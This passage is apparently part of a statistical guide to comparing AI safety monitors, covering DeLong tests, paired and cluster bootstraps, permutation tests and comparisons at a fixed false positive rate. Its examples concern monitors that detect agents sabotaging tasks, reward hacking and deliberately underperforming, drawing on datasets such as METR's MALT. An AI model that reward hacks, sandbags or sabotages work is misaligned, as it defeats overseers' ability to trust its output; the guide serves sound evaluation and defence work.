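χ² = Σ (AUROC − mean AUROC)² / [SE² × (1 − r)]

Suppose three monitors have AUROCs of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.85, each with a standard error of 0.022, and the estimates have a correlation of 0.6 for every pair. The joint test gives χ² = 6.54 with two degrees of freedom (p = 0.038), so the evaluator can conclude that the three AUROCs are not all equal. Pairwise tests give p = 0.011 for 0.90 against 0.85, p = 0.13 for 0.90 against 0.87, and p = 0.31 for 0.87 against 0.85. The significant joint result therefore does not establish that the top monitor is better than the runner-up.

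MedCalc, whose software handles up to six curves, recommends running the joint test before any pairwise tests. But the joint test needs a reasonably large sample. *A Generalized Empirical Likelihood Approach for Two-Group Comparisons Given a U-Statistic Constraint* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2015) simulated a chi-squared test on two areas at once and found that it rejected true hypotheses somewhat too often in small samples. The joint test also can't be computed if two monitors rank the cases identically, because the matrix L S Lᵀ then has no inverse.

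### A faster calculation from ranks

Computing placements directly means comparing every positive with every negative. With 10,000 positives and 100,000 negatives, that is a billion comparisons for each monitor. In 2014, Xu Sun and Weichao Xu published a much faster algorithm that sorts the scores instead, which takes roughly two million comparisons for a test set of this size. *ROC Analysis Tool Based on DeLong's Method* (2015) gives the code for it.

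The algorithm ranks each positive case twice, once among all cases and once among the positives only. The lowest score has rank 1, and tied cases share the average of the ranks they occupy (the *midrank*). The rank among all cases counts both positives and negatives, so subtracting the rank among positives leaves the number of negatives that score lower than the case, plus half the number that tie with it.

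Monitor B gives P3 a score of 3, which ties it with N5 for third and fourth place among the nine cases, so P3's midrank is 3.5. Its rank among the four positives is 1. The difference between the two ranks is 2.5, which again gives 2.5/5 = 0.50. For a negative, the evaluator divides the difference between its two ranks by m and subtracts the result from 1. N1 has a midrank of 7.5 among all nine cases and rank 5 among the negatives, which gives 1 − 2.5/4 = 0.375.

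The rank trick is older than the 2014 paper. A program that Hanley last updated in April 2002 computes the placements the same way.

The fast algorithm gives the same results as the original formulas, so speed is the only reason to prefer it. Speed matters most when software repeats the test many times. *powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) uses the fast algorithm in a tool that estimates the necessary sample size by running the DeLong test on many simulated data sets. *Linearithmic and unbiased implementation of DeLong's algorithm for comparing the areas* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a more recent algorithm that is similarly fast and computes the unbiased variance.

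### Tied scores

Prompted monitors that score from 1 to 10 produce many ties. The DeLong test can handle them as long as each tie counts as half in both the AUROC and the placements. Midranks do this automatically.

The data set that Hanley included with the program shows how much this rule can affect the AUROC. It contains 15 patients, six of them positive, each rated from 1 to 5 on two tests. Of the 54 pairs of a positive and a negative patient, 18 are tied on the first test and 17 on the second. With half credit for ties, the AUROCs are 0.759 and 0.806, and the DeLong test gives a standard error of 0.041 for the difference and a p-value of about 0.26. The AUROCs would be 0.593 and 0.648 with no credit, and 0.926 and 0.963 with full credit.

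Both errors are easy to make. The AUROC formula printed in *powerROC* counts each positive-negative pair as 1 if the positive scores higher and 0 otherwise. This is harmless for predictions with many decimal places, but an evaluator who copied it for 1-to-10 scores would give ties no credit. A program that sorts cases by score and draws the ROC curve one case at a time can give ties full credit if the positives come first in the file.

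A coarse scale also tends to lower the AUROC. For the brain scans, the area computed directly from the five-point ratings was 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to them had an area of 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attributed the difference to the coarseness of the scale. A difference in AUROC between a probe with finely graded scores and a prompted model with ten possible scores may therefore be partly due to the output format.

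Whether the ties matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer who will deploy the prompted model with its ten scores should leave the ties in, because no threshold can separate two transcripts that both received a 4. A researcher who wants to know how well the model can distinguish dangerous cases should first obtain a finer score, for example from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers.

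### When the normal approximation fails

The DeLong test works well in ordinary conditions. Chen and colleagues simulated pairs of equally good monitors 20,000 times in each of several settings, with 50 to 100 cases in one class and 50 to 200 in the other. A test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in 5% of these comparisons, and the DeLong test did so in 4.4% to 5.4%. However, the true AUROCs in these simulations ranged from 0.50 to about 0.86, and developers often compare monitors that have higher AUROCs.

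AUROC estimates near the upper limit of 1 have a lopsided distribution. Yu and colleagues simulated comparisons with true AUROCs of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The DeLong test's false positive rate stayed reasonably close to the intended 5% in many settings, but less so with small samples at an AUROC of 0.95.

The variance estimate is useless when a monitor's AUROC is exactly 1. If a monitor ranks every positive above every negative, all its placements are 1 and its estimated variance is 0, even though it could still make mistakes on other data. If monitor A had given N1 a 3 instead of a 5, its AUROC would be 1, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.158, which is monitor B's standard error alone. If both monitors are perfect on the test set, the estimated variance of the difference is 0. R Documentation's *roc.test*, which describes the pROC package's comparison function, warns that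 the p-value is then always 1 and that this is misleading.

A monitor with a perfect result on a small test set may still make many errors on new cases. If all 30 positives in a test set score above every negative, the data are still compatible with a population in which nearly 10% of positives would score below the highest of those negatives. Two monitors with perfect results could therefore differ considerably, and detecting the difference would require harder cases or more of them.

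Test sets for monitors often have thousands of harmless cases and only a few dangerous ones. The term for the positives, s²₊/m, then dominates the variance, and adding more negatives barely reduces it. The evaluator also has to estimate s²₊ from very few differences, while the normal distribution assumes the variance is known. With 10 positives and a very large number of negatives, a z of 2.1 gives p = 0.036 under the normal distribution. A t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which allows for a variance estimated from ten values, gives p = 0.065.

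A developer may compare a monitor with a slightly modified version of itself. If the two rank all cases identically, the difference in AUROC and its estimated standard error are both 0, so z is 0 divided by 0. The modelsight package, which contains a Python version of the fast algorithm, does not guard against this. Identical rankings can be correct and expected, for example if the new version only rescales the old scores.

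When two monitors differ on only a few cases, the DeLong test can return a p-value that looks ordinary but is unreliable. Suppose A and B rank 100 positives and 100 negatives in the same order, except that A places four of the positives above ten more negatives each than B does, with no negative involved twice. Their AUROCs then differ by 40 pairs out of 10,000, or 0.004, and the DeLong test gives z = 1.97 and p = 0.049. But this result depends on only four positives, and if each had been equally likely to favour either monitor, all four would have favoured the same one with probability 0.125. It is therefore worth counting how many placements differ between two similar monitors before trusting the p-value.

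### Mistakes in running the test

The test requires each row to hold both monitors' scores for the same case. Shuffling one monitor's scores within a class leaves both AUROCs unchanged, so the mistake is easy to miss. If B's scores for N1 and N3 were swapped, the AUROCs would still be 0.95 and 0.80, but the standard error would rise from 0.140 to 0.187. Software can't always detect this. According to R Documentation, pROC treats two curves as paired if their lists of labels are identical. Two files that both list the positives first would pass this check even if their transcripts were in different orders. Joining the files on a case identifier avoids the problem.

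A higher score must also mean the same thing for both monitors. If one monitor gives the probability that a transcript is dangerous and the other the probability that it is safe, the evaluator has to reverse one set of scores first. The pROC function prints a warning when the directions differ but still runs the test. Hanley's program has a setting for the direction of each scale.

In the Python package modelsight, the function that calculates the p-value returns its base-10 logarithm, and a separate function converts this back to the p-value. An evaluator who used only the first function on the nine transcripts would get −0.55 instead of 0.28.

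### Independent cases and fixed monitors

The variance formula assumes that each positive and each negative is an independent draw from the population, which is often untrue in evaluations of language models. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of wrong answers and compared it with simpler methods on 1,953 responses. The detector had an AUROC of 0.863, against 0.649 for the best simple single-pass method, and the difference was significant under the DeLong test. Their data include answers from seven language models, and several responses can share a question, so the real standard error is probably larger than the calculated one. Even if every question had seven responses that carried no more information than one, the gap would still be about five standard errors, so the dependence hardly matters here. Testing a gap of 0.02 would require a method that accounts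 for clusters, such as resampling whole questions.

The monitors must also be fixed before they are scored on the test data. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the DeLong test compares two finished models on cases independent of their training data. It estimates how much the gap would vary with a new draw of test cases, but not how much it would vary if the monitors were retrained. The test isn't valid for nested models scored on their own training data, or for cross-validated scores without further work.

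For a prompted monitor, "fixed" includes the prompt. If a developer reads the monitor's errors on the test set, rewrites the prompt and runs the monitor again on the same cases, the developer has in effect trained it on those cases. The new AUROC will tend to be too high, and the DeLong test does not correct for this. Choosing an operating threshold afterwards does not affect the DeLong test, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

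Picking the best of many versions on the test set causes a similar problem. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, fine-tuned two language models to predict dementia from health records and evaluated 504 configurations on the same 853 people. The two models' best configurations had AUROCs of 0.849 and 0.839, with a DeLong p-value of 0.235 for the difference. Pairing made this comparison much more precise. About 190 people were positive, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.018, and an unpaired analysis would give a standard error of about 0.026 for the difference. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.008.

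The 95% interval for the difference would then run from roughly −0.01 to 0.03. That calculation assumes the researchers chose both configurations in advance, but each was the best of 252 on those same 853 people, so both AUROCs are probably somewhat too high. The bias may largely cancel in the difference, because the researchers tried the same number of configurations for each model. It would not cancel if a developer compared the best of 252 new monitors with a single existing one.

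## The paired bootstrap, permutation tests and the choice of what to resample

The DeLong formula covers only the AUROC and assumes that every test case is an independent draw. Resampling methods work for almost any measure and can allow for groups of related cases. A computer builds thousands of artificial test sets from the real one and recalculates the gap between the monitors on each. The evaluator has to decide whether the computer draws single transcripts, whole tasks or something larger. When the cases are related, that decision can matter much more than the choice of statistical test.

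### The paired bootstrap

A bootstrap uses the test set as a stand-in for the population. Drawing cases from it with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, imitates the draw of a fresh test set. For monitors A and B, with m positives and n negatives, the procedure is:

```
repeat 2,000 times:
    draw m positives and n negatives, with replacement
    compute A's AUROC on the drawn cases
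    compute B's AUROC on the same drawn cases
    store the difference, A − B
```

The standard deviation of the stored differences estimates the standard error of the gap. In the pROC package, Robin and colleagues use this standard error in the same z-test as the DeLong method, and they found that the p-values from the two methods agreed very well.

The nine transcripts from the earlier sections are few enough that the bootstrap can be computed exactly, without simulation. The gap is 0.15 and its bootstrap standard error is 0.130, slightly below DeLong's 0.140. That gives z = 1.16 and p = 0.25.

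Both AUROCs in a replicate must come from the same drawn cases. If the evaluator draws cases separately for monitors A and B, the covariance disappears and the analysis is in effect unpaired. On the nine transcripts, the standard error rises to 0.165, and the increase is greater when the monitors are similar.

This mistake is easy to make in code. Many libraries have a function that returns bootstrap AUROCs for one monitor, and an evaluator may call it twice and subtract the two lists. Drawing the case numbers once per replicate and passing them to both calculations avoids the problem. Published comparisons often give an interval for each monitor but none for the difference. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) compared six signals for detecting deceptive answers and gave each AUROC its own bootstrap interval. On one benchmark, the AUROC was 0.884 for a language model's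 low stated belief in its answer and 0.732 for its low willingness to defend the answer. Both signals came from the same responses, so an interval for the difference would have needed no new data.

### Three intervals from the same replicates

The *standard-error interval* is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors. The *percentile interval* runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the stored differences. On the nine transcripts, the first runs from −0.10 to 0.40 and the second from 0 to 0.45.

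The percentile interval has a lower limit of exactly 0 because A ordered each of the 20 positive–negative pairs at least as well as B did. No resample of these cases can put B ahead, and about 15% produce a tie. A fresh set of nine transcripts could easily favour B, so the limit of 0 is an artefact of the small sample. On a large test set the two intervals are nearly the same. If they differ noticeably, the evaluator probably has too few cases, or a few cases that dominate the result.

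The *BCa interval* (bias-corrected and accelerated), which Bradley Efron published in 1987, also uses percentiles of the stored differences but shifts which ones it takes. The first correction, z₀, depends on the share of replicates that fall below the observed gap. It is the point on the standard normal curve with that share to its left, so it is 0 if the share is exactly half. The second, a, allows for a standard error that changes with the true value, and software estimates it by leaving out one case at a time. The lower limit is the percentile

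Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The upper limit has +1.96 in place of −1.96. Suppose 54% of the replicates fall below the observed gap and a is 0. Then z₀ is 0.10, and the evaluator takes the 3.9th and 98.5th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th.

BCa is worth using when the distribution of stored differences is skewed, as it often is when AUROCs approach 1. It does not make the interval reliable when the test set has only a handful of positives, because z₀ and a are then rough estimates too. None of the three intervals is useful when both monitors rank every positive above every negative, because every resample then gives a difference of 0.

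Percentile limits need more replicates than a standard error does. With 2,000 replicates, simulation noise changes the estimated standard error by about 1.6% but moves each percentile limit by about 6% of a standard error. With 10,000 replicates, the limits move by less than 3% of a standard error. Robin and colleagues similarly advise that 2,000 replicates make only the first significant digit of an interval reliable, and 10,000 the second. If the lower limit is close to zero, a different random seed can change whether the interval includes zero, so the evaluator should use more replicates and report the seed. Extra replicates reduce simulation noise but not the uncertainty due to the limited size of the test set.

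### Fixed class counts and one-class replicates

The procedure above is a *stratified* bootstrap, pROC's default, which draws exactly m positives and n negatives each time. It suits a test set whose builders decided how many cases of each class to collect, as they usually must when the risk is rare. If the cases are a random sample of traffic, the number of positives would vary from sample to sample, so the bootstrap should draw from all the cases together. The choice has little effect on an AUROC difference unless one class is small, but it has more effect on measures that depend on how common the positives are, such as the share of flags that are correct.

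Drawing from all the cases together can produce a replicate with only one class, for which the AUROC is undefined. On the nine transcripts this happens about once in 175 draws. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared two ways of detecting a model's wrong answers with 2,000 paired replicates, and discarded any that contained a single class. Discarding such replicates is harmless when they are rare. With only three positives in a large test set, about 5% of replicates contain no positives, and collecting more positives is the right response. Code that records a single-class replicate as 0 or 0.5 without warning will distort the interval.

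Fixing the class counts prevents this failure but adds no information. With four positives, an average of one replicate in 64 contains the same positive four times.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test starts from the hypothesis that monitors A and B are interchangeable, which means that swapping their scores on any case would produce equally likely data. In each round, the evaluator uses a computer to swap the two scores on each case independently with probability one half, then recalculates the difference between the monitors. After many rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds with a difference at least as large as the observed difference. To avoid a p-value of zero, the evaluator adds one to both the count of such rounds and the total number of rounds.

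The two monitors' scores must be on a common scale before the permutation test exchanges them. Suppose A gives scores from 1 to 10 and B gives probabilities. Exchanging the scores for a dangerous transcript could put 0.97 in A's column, where it would be lower than every score A gave, and the clearest positive could become the lowest-ranked case. Converting each monitor's scores to ranks from 1 to the number of cases, then exchanging the ranks, avoids this problem. The conversion leaves each monitor's AUROC unchanged. Two prompted models that both score from 1 to 10 also need this step if one of them rarely scores above 5.

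Venkatraman and Begg (1996), in *A distribution-free procedure for comparing receiver operating characteristic curves*, designed such a test for whole ROC curves. Hossain and Sumi (2013), in *Comparing Two Diagnostic Processes*, set out the steps:

1. Rank the cases separately for each monitor.
2. Let both monitors flag the same number of cases, and take the difference in their numbers of errors. Do this for every possible number of flags and add up the absolute differences.
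3. Exchange the two ranks within each case on a coin toss, rank each column again and break the resulting ties at random.
4. Recalculate the sum from step 2, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

The absolute values matter when two curves cross. Monitor A may make fewer errors when few cases are flagged, and monitor B may make fewer when many are. These advantages cancel in the AUROC but add up in Venkatraman and Begg's sum.

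In 2005, Bandos and colleagues kept the exchanges within cases but used the difference in AUROC as the statistic. The nine transcripts allow 2⁹ = 512 patterns of exchanges, few enough to list. With tied ranks left as they are, 128 of these patterns give an AUROC difference of at least 0.15 in either direction, so p = 0.25. The bootstrap also gave p = 0.25, and DeLong's test gave p = 0.28.

Hossain and Sumi simulated the three tests 1,000 times in each of many settings. These are the shares of significant results at the 5% level with 80 positives, 80 negatives and a correlation of 0.5 between the monitors' scores:

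| True situation | DeLong | Bandos | Venkatraman–Begg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical curves, AUROC 0.80 | 5.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Crossing curves, both AUROCs 0.80 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 41.0% |
| Non-crossing curves, AUROCs 0.70 and 0.80 | 71.2% | 70.2% | 68.0% |
| Crossing curves, AUROCs 0.70 and 0.80 | 59.7% | 60.8% | 81.2% |

The Venkatraman–Begg test loses little power when one monitor is better everywhere, and detects far more differences when the curves cross. But a significant result does not identify the better monitor, and the difference may lie in a part of the curve that nobody will use. Robin and colleagues compared two predictors of poor recovery in 141 patients with a brain haemorrhage. The Venkatraman–Begg test gave p = 0.004, but the two predictors had almost the same partial area at false positive rates below 10% (p = 0.8), the only rates that mattered for the clinical decision.

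The null hypothesis of the Bandos test is also stronger than equal areas. Exchanging ranks is strictly valid only if the monitors are interchangeable, which requires identical curves. This hardly mattered in the simulations, where the test still rejected about 5% of the time when the curves crossed but had equal areas, but it can matter in other designs. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) examined AUROC differences between two separate groups of people and showed that a plain permutation test can be invalid when the groups contain different proportions of positives. Its remedy is to divide the difference by its standard error, both in the real data and in every permutation, which makes the test approximately valid in large samples. The same precaution is sensible for two monitors whose curves have clearly different shapes.

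*A modified sign test for comparing paired ROC curves* (Braun and Alonzo, 2008) avoids the scale problem with a test that shuffles the positive and negative labels within each monitor, so a score never moves from one monitor's scale to the other's.

Permutation tests have a practical drawback for evaluators who have set a margin for non-inferiority or equivalence, because they need an interval for the difference in AUROC. The function described in R Documentation's *roc.perm.test* runs the Venkatraman–Begg test and returns a test statistic and a p-value, but no such interval.

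### Related cases and the design effect

Test sets for monitors often contain several runs of the same scenario. An agent that attempts sabotage five times in one software project leaves five similar transcripts, and a monitor that misses one will probably miss others. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*. Resampling individual transcripts treats the five as independent evidence, which makes the interval too narrow.

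The *design effect* measures how much the clustering inflates the variance. For clusters of equal size k, with a correlation ρ between any two values in the same cluster, it is

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

With 40 scenarios, five positive runs in each, and a within-scenario correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 200 positives therefore carry as much information as 200/3, or about 67, independent ones, and the standard error is √3 ≈ 1.73 times what it would be if all the runs were independent.

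Suppose A leads B by 0.025 on this test set, the placement differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.15 among the positives, and there are enough independent negatives that their contribution to the standard error is negligible. The naive standard error, which treats the 200 positives as independent, is 0.15/√200 = 0.0106 and gives p = 0.02. With a design effect of 3, the correct standard error is 0.0106 × √3 = 0.0184, which gives p = 0.17. Using the naive standard error here, a nominal 95% interval would cover the true difference only 74% of the time, and a test at the 5% level would find a difference between equally good monitors in 26% of comparisons.

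Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023) found failures of this size in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC*, which simulated repeated blood tests on 100 pigs, with six samples from each. When 45% of the variance came from differences between animals, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for an AUROC covered the true value in 74% to 82% of simulations. When nearly all of the variance came from those differences, coverage was 55% to 65%. A *cluster bootstrap*, which draws whole animals with replacement and keeps all of each drawn animal's samples, had coverage of about 94% throughout.

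For monitors, the only change to the procedure is that the computer draws scenarios and takes every transcript that belongs to them, with both monitors' scores. The number of positives then varies between replicates. Pang and colleagues also tried a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws animals and then resamples within each one. When the animals hardly differed, its intervals covered the true value 99% of the time and were wider than necessary, so the plain cluster bootstrap is the better default.

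A formula can replace the simulation. Miller gives one for the difference between two average scores, and its logic carries over to AUROCs through the placements of the DeLong method. For each case, let d be A's placement minus B's, and let D be the gap in AUROC. For each cluster c, add up (d − D)/m over its positives and (d − D)/n over its negatives, and call the total T꜀. With G clusters,

Var(A − B) = G/(G − 1) × Σ T꜀²

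Resampling whole scenarios also handles those that contain both an attack and a harmless run, where errors on the two runs may partly offset each other. Miller found that clustering made standard errors 3.05 times as large on one set of reading-comprehension questions grouped by passage, but only 1.10 times as large on another. The size of the correction therefore can't be guessed just from knowing that a test set has clusters.

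The relevant ρ is the correlation between paired differences, which may be much lower than the correlation between scores because a scenario's difficulty cancels if it is equally hard for both monitors. In *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data*, Iparragirre, Lumley and Barrio (2026) simulated two equally good models on clustered samples and found that this cancellation does happen, but not reliably. An ordinary bootstrap of single cases worked well when the variables that distinguished the models were related to the clusters in the same way, but it found false differences too often when those relationships differed.

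Both patterns appeared in their US health survey data, where the models predicted diabetes. For one pair of models, the ordinary bootstrap gave a standard error of 0.004 for the difference, while methods that allowed for the clusters gave 0.002. For another pair, the ordinary bootstrap gave 0.014 and the methods that allowed for the clusters gave 0.017. Two monitors built on the same language model may resemble the first pair, but a probe and a prompted model could easily fail on different scenarios. The evaluator can run both bootstraps and compare them, but should decide beforehand to rely on the clustered result.

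### Which unit suits which claim

MALT, a data set from the AI agent evaluation organisation METR, has several candidate units for resampling. Its 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems come from 21 models and 403 tasks, which are grouped into 86 families of related tasks. METR used prompted language models as monitors for reward hacking and for *sandbagging*, which means deliberate underperformance. The best monitors had AUROCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

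The right unit depends on what the evaluator wants to claim:

| The claim is about | Unit to resample | Number in MALT |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of the same tasks | Transcripts, within each task | 10,919 |
| New tasks from the same families | Tasks, within each family | 403 |
| New families of tasks | Task families | 86 |
| New AI agents | Agent models | 21 |

A developer who predicts which monitor will do better on next year's work is usually making the third or fourth claim. METR used "stratified bootstrapping" to calculate the error ranges of its ROC curves and does not mention clustering. If it resampled individual transcripts, the ranges apply to new runs of much the same tasks by the same agents and are probably too narrow for broader claims.

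Even weak correlations within clusters matter when the clusters are large. METR tested the monitors on the 2,690 transcripts that people had reviewed. If these were spread evenly over the 86 families, each family would have about 31. A correlation of only 0.1 within families would then give a design effect of about 4, and the 2,690 transcripts would provide less information than 700 independent ones.

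The reward-hacking comparison is limited more tightly by its small number of positives. METR's breakdown lists 98 transcripts with this behaviour and 1,014 reviewed harmless ones. If all the transcripts were independent, an AUROC of 0.96 would have a standard error of about 0.014, almost all of it from the positives. A design effect of 3 among the positives would raise it to 0.024. METR calls these estimates noisy and gives a range of 0.79 to 0.89 for one monitor, o4-mini.

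For claims about new agents, MALT has far fewer than 21 useful units. All 1,505 transcripts in which METR prompted an agent to sandbag came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two others, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, produced 988 of the 1,014 reviewed harmless runs. In a bootstrap that draws 21 models with replacement, any given model is missing from 36% of the replicates, so more than a third of them would contain almost no sandbagging. No resampling scheme can estimate how monitors vary across sandbagging agents when nearly all the sandbagging comes from one. The claim should therefore be limited to sandbagging by Claude 3.7 Sonnet under METR's prompts. The reward hacking transcripts are spread across more models, but 44 of the 98 came from o3.

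Some transcripts in MALT share a task and some share an agent, and neither grouping contains the other. With enough tasks and enough agents, an evaluator can add the variance clustered by task to the variance clustered by agent, then subtract the variance clustered by task–agent combination.

The choice of unit can also change the measure. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of reward-hacking monitors, calculates the AUROC separately for each programming problem and averages the results. It could use only the 239 of its 315 test problems that had both hacked and honest runs. A pooled AUROC also compares hacked runs of one problem with honest runs of another, so a monitor can score well by recognising which problems are often hacked. The within-problem average removes that advantage. *hacktrace* resamples whole problems 2,000 times, keeping the monitors' scores paired and the trained monitors and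 labels fixed.

### When there are few clusters

The cluster bootstrap underestimates the variance when there are few clusters. If it draws G clusters with replacement from G, its variance estimate is about (G − 1)/G of the correct value. The estimate is therefore about 2.5% too low with 40 scenarios, but 50% too low with two clusters. Iparragirre and colleagues' survey had 15 strata with two clusters in each, and the bootstrap resampled clusters within each stratum. For two models with AUROCs of 0.798 and 0.802, this uncorrected bootstrap gave p = 0.033, while two corrected methods gave 0.14 and 0.15.

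One correction is to draw G − 1 clusters instead of G and give each drawn cluster a weight of G/(G − 1). The other is the jackknife, which needs no random draws. The evaluator leaves out one cluster at a time, recalculates the gap D₍₋g₎ without it, and computes

Var(A − B) = (G − 1)/G × Σ (D₍₋g₎ − D)²

The two corrections gave nearly identical results in all the simulations. When there are few clusters, it is also prudent to replace 1.96 with the critical value from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.26 for ten clusters and 2.78 for five.

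A permutation test can swap the two monitors' ranks for whole clusters at a time. This preserves each cluster's internal structure, but G clusters allow only 2ᴳ patterns of swaps. With five clusters there are 32 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and no difference between the monitors, however large, can be significant at the 5% level.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026), an analysis of language-model leaderboards, had only 12 code repositories to use as clusters in one benchmark and three issue categories in another. It used a *wild-cluster bootstrap*, which keeps every cluster in every replicate but multiplies each cluster's deviations by a random number. The same number applies to all tasks in a repository and all models tested on them. The paper reasonably treats the results as a stress test, because no theory guarantees their accuracy with so few clusters.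 If a monitor's lead disappears under this test, the evaluator should not rely on it, but a lead that remains with three clusters is only weak evidence that the monitor is better.

When there are only a few clusters, reporting the gap for each one is often more informative. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public data sets on reward hacking, including MALT and TRACE. Language models used as monitors had pooled AUROCs from 0.817 to 0.962, but the four strongest were less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other nine. A developer whose agents use tools over many steps, as those in MALT do, would learn more from that pattern than from an interval around the pooled AUROC.

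### Choosing between the methods

The DeLong test is the best choice for comparing AUROCs when the cases are independent and each class has at least a few dozen. It gives a confidence interval as well as a p-value, uses no random numbers, and agrees closely with the bootstrap. Running a bootstrap as well is a quick way to check the code.

The paired bootstrap is preferable when cases come in clusters or the measure is not the full AUROC, such as a partial area or the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. It should resample the largest unit over which the evaluator wants to generalise. If there are fewer than about 20 of these units, the cluster jackknife with a t distribution is safer.

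Permutation tests are useful in two narrower cases. The Venkatraman–Begg test can detect different ROC curves in two monitors with similar AUROCs, which is a reason to compare them at the intended operating threshold. The Bandos test is useful for small sets of independent cases, where the normal approximation is doubtful. In Hossain and Sumi's simulations with 20 positives and 20 negatives, the DeLong test rejected a true null hypothesis in up to 7.4% of runs, and the Bandos test in at most 6.5%.

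## Comparing monitors at a fixed false positive rate

A deployed monitor runs at one threshold, which developers usually set by how many false alarms their reviewers can handle. A team that can review 1% of harmless traffic needs the monitor that catches the most positives at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The monitor with the highest AUROC may be a different one, because most of the area under a ROC curve lies at FPRs too high for reviewers to handle.

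### When ROC curves cross

Suppose two monitors, C and D, have these true positive rates (TPRs), with straight lines between the points:

| FPR | C: TPR | D: TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Monitor C has a higher AUROC than monitor D (0.91 versus 0.86) because it catches more positives at FPRs above about 9%, where their ROC curves cross. D is better at lower FPRs. At an FPR of 1%, D catches 55 of every 100 positives and C catches 20.

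*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a monitor that predicts whether a language model will refuse a request. Training it to maximise only the area under the ROC curve below 10% FPR lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to give 10% FPR, its TPR rose from 0.778 to 0.811 and its actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This shows that AUROC and TPR at a target FPR can disagree. It does not establish a better way to train monitors, because the author had already seen the test results and the same approach aimed at 5% FPR cut the TPR from 0.719 to 0.574.

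Small crossings between ROC curves are often noise. *TriTower-m6Am* compares programs that predict chemical modifications of mRNA. The combined model has the highest AUROC (0.776), but at an FPR of 30% it finds 69.4% of the 320 modified sites, while one of its components finds 71.6%, a difference of seven sites. The combined model also leads an older program by seven sites at the same FPR, and the bootstrap interval for that lead includes zero.

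### What each measure rewards

The choice of measure decides which of C and D wins:

| Measure | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Partial AUROC for FPRs up to 0.10, as an average TPR | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Best balanced accuracy at any threshold | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Precision at 1% FPR, with one positive per 1,000 cases | 2.0% | 5.2% |

AUROC uses every case and suits early development, before anyone has chosen a threshold.

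Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve over a limited range of FPRs. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average TPR in that range. It excludes FPRs that are too high to be acceptable and varies less than the TPR at a single FPR, but the evaluator has to fix the range in advance because the choice can change which monitor leads. For FPRs up to 0.20, D still has the higher average TPR (0.67 to C's 0.65), but for FPRs up to 0.30, C does (0.74 to D's 0.72). A narrow range also leaves less data for the comparison. In *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, two genetic markers for ovarian cancer differ significantly in full AUROC (p = 0.027) but not in the partial area for FPRs up to 0.20 (p = 0.141).

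TPR at a fixed FPR directly measures what matters in deployment, which is the share of positives a monitor catches at a tolerable false alarm rate. It is also the noisiest of these measures, because a few high-scoring negatives determine the threshold.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of negatives that the monitor does not flag. It can be computed for monitors that give only a verdict, and a monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5 whatever the mix of cases. But it gives a point of FPR the same weight as a point of TPR. If one case in 1,000 is positive, that weighting is right only when a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. C reaches its best balanced accuracy at an FPR of 20%, which is 20 times too high for a team that can review only enough cases for an FPR of 1%.

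Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is what reviewers experience. With π for the share of positives in deployment,

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The evaluator should calculate precision by putting a realistic π into this formula, not by counting flags on the test set. At 1% FPR, D's precision would be 98% on a test set that is half positive, but only 5.2% with one positive per 1,000 cases. If both monitors have the same FPR, precision ranks them in the same order as TPR, but the developer can also use it to judge whether the better one is usable.

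When a monitor's review budget is known, the best primary measure is its true positive rate at the false positive rate the budget allows, with that false positive rate chosen before the comparison.

### McNemar's test for thresholds fixed in advance

If the developer sets both thresholds before scoring the test cases, each monitor either flags a case or does not. Suppose monitors A and B score 100 independent positives:

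| | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 70 | 14 | 84 |
| A misses | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Monitor A has a TPR of 0.84 and monitor B has a TPR of 0.74. Their 95% Wilson intervals, which stay reliable for proportions in small samples, overlap: 0.76 to 0.90 for A and 0.65 to 0.82 for B. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.08.

McNemar's test uses only the 18 positives on which the monitors disagree. The 82 on which they agree carry no information about which is better. If A and B had the same TPR in the wider population, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the chance that 18 tosses split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4:

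p = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3) + C(18,4)] / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 4,048 / 262,144 = 0.03

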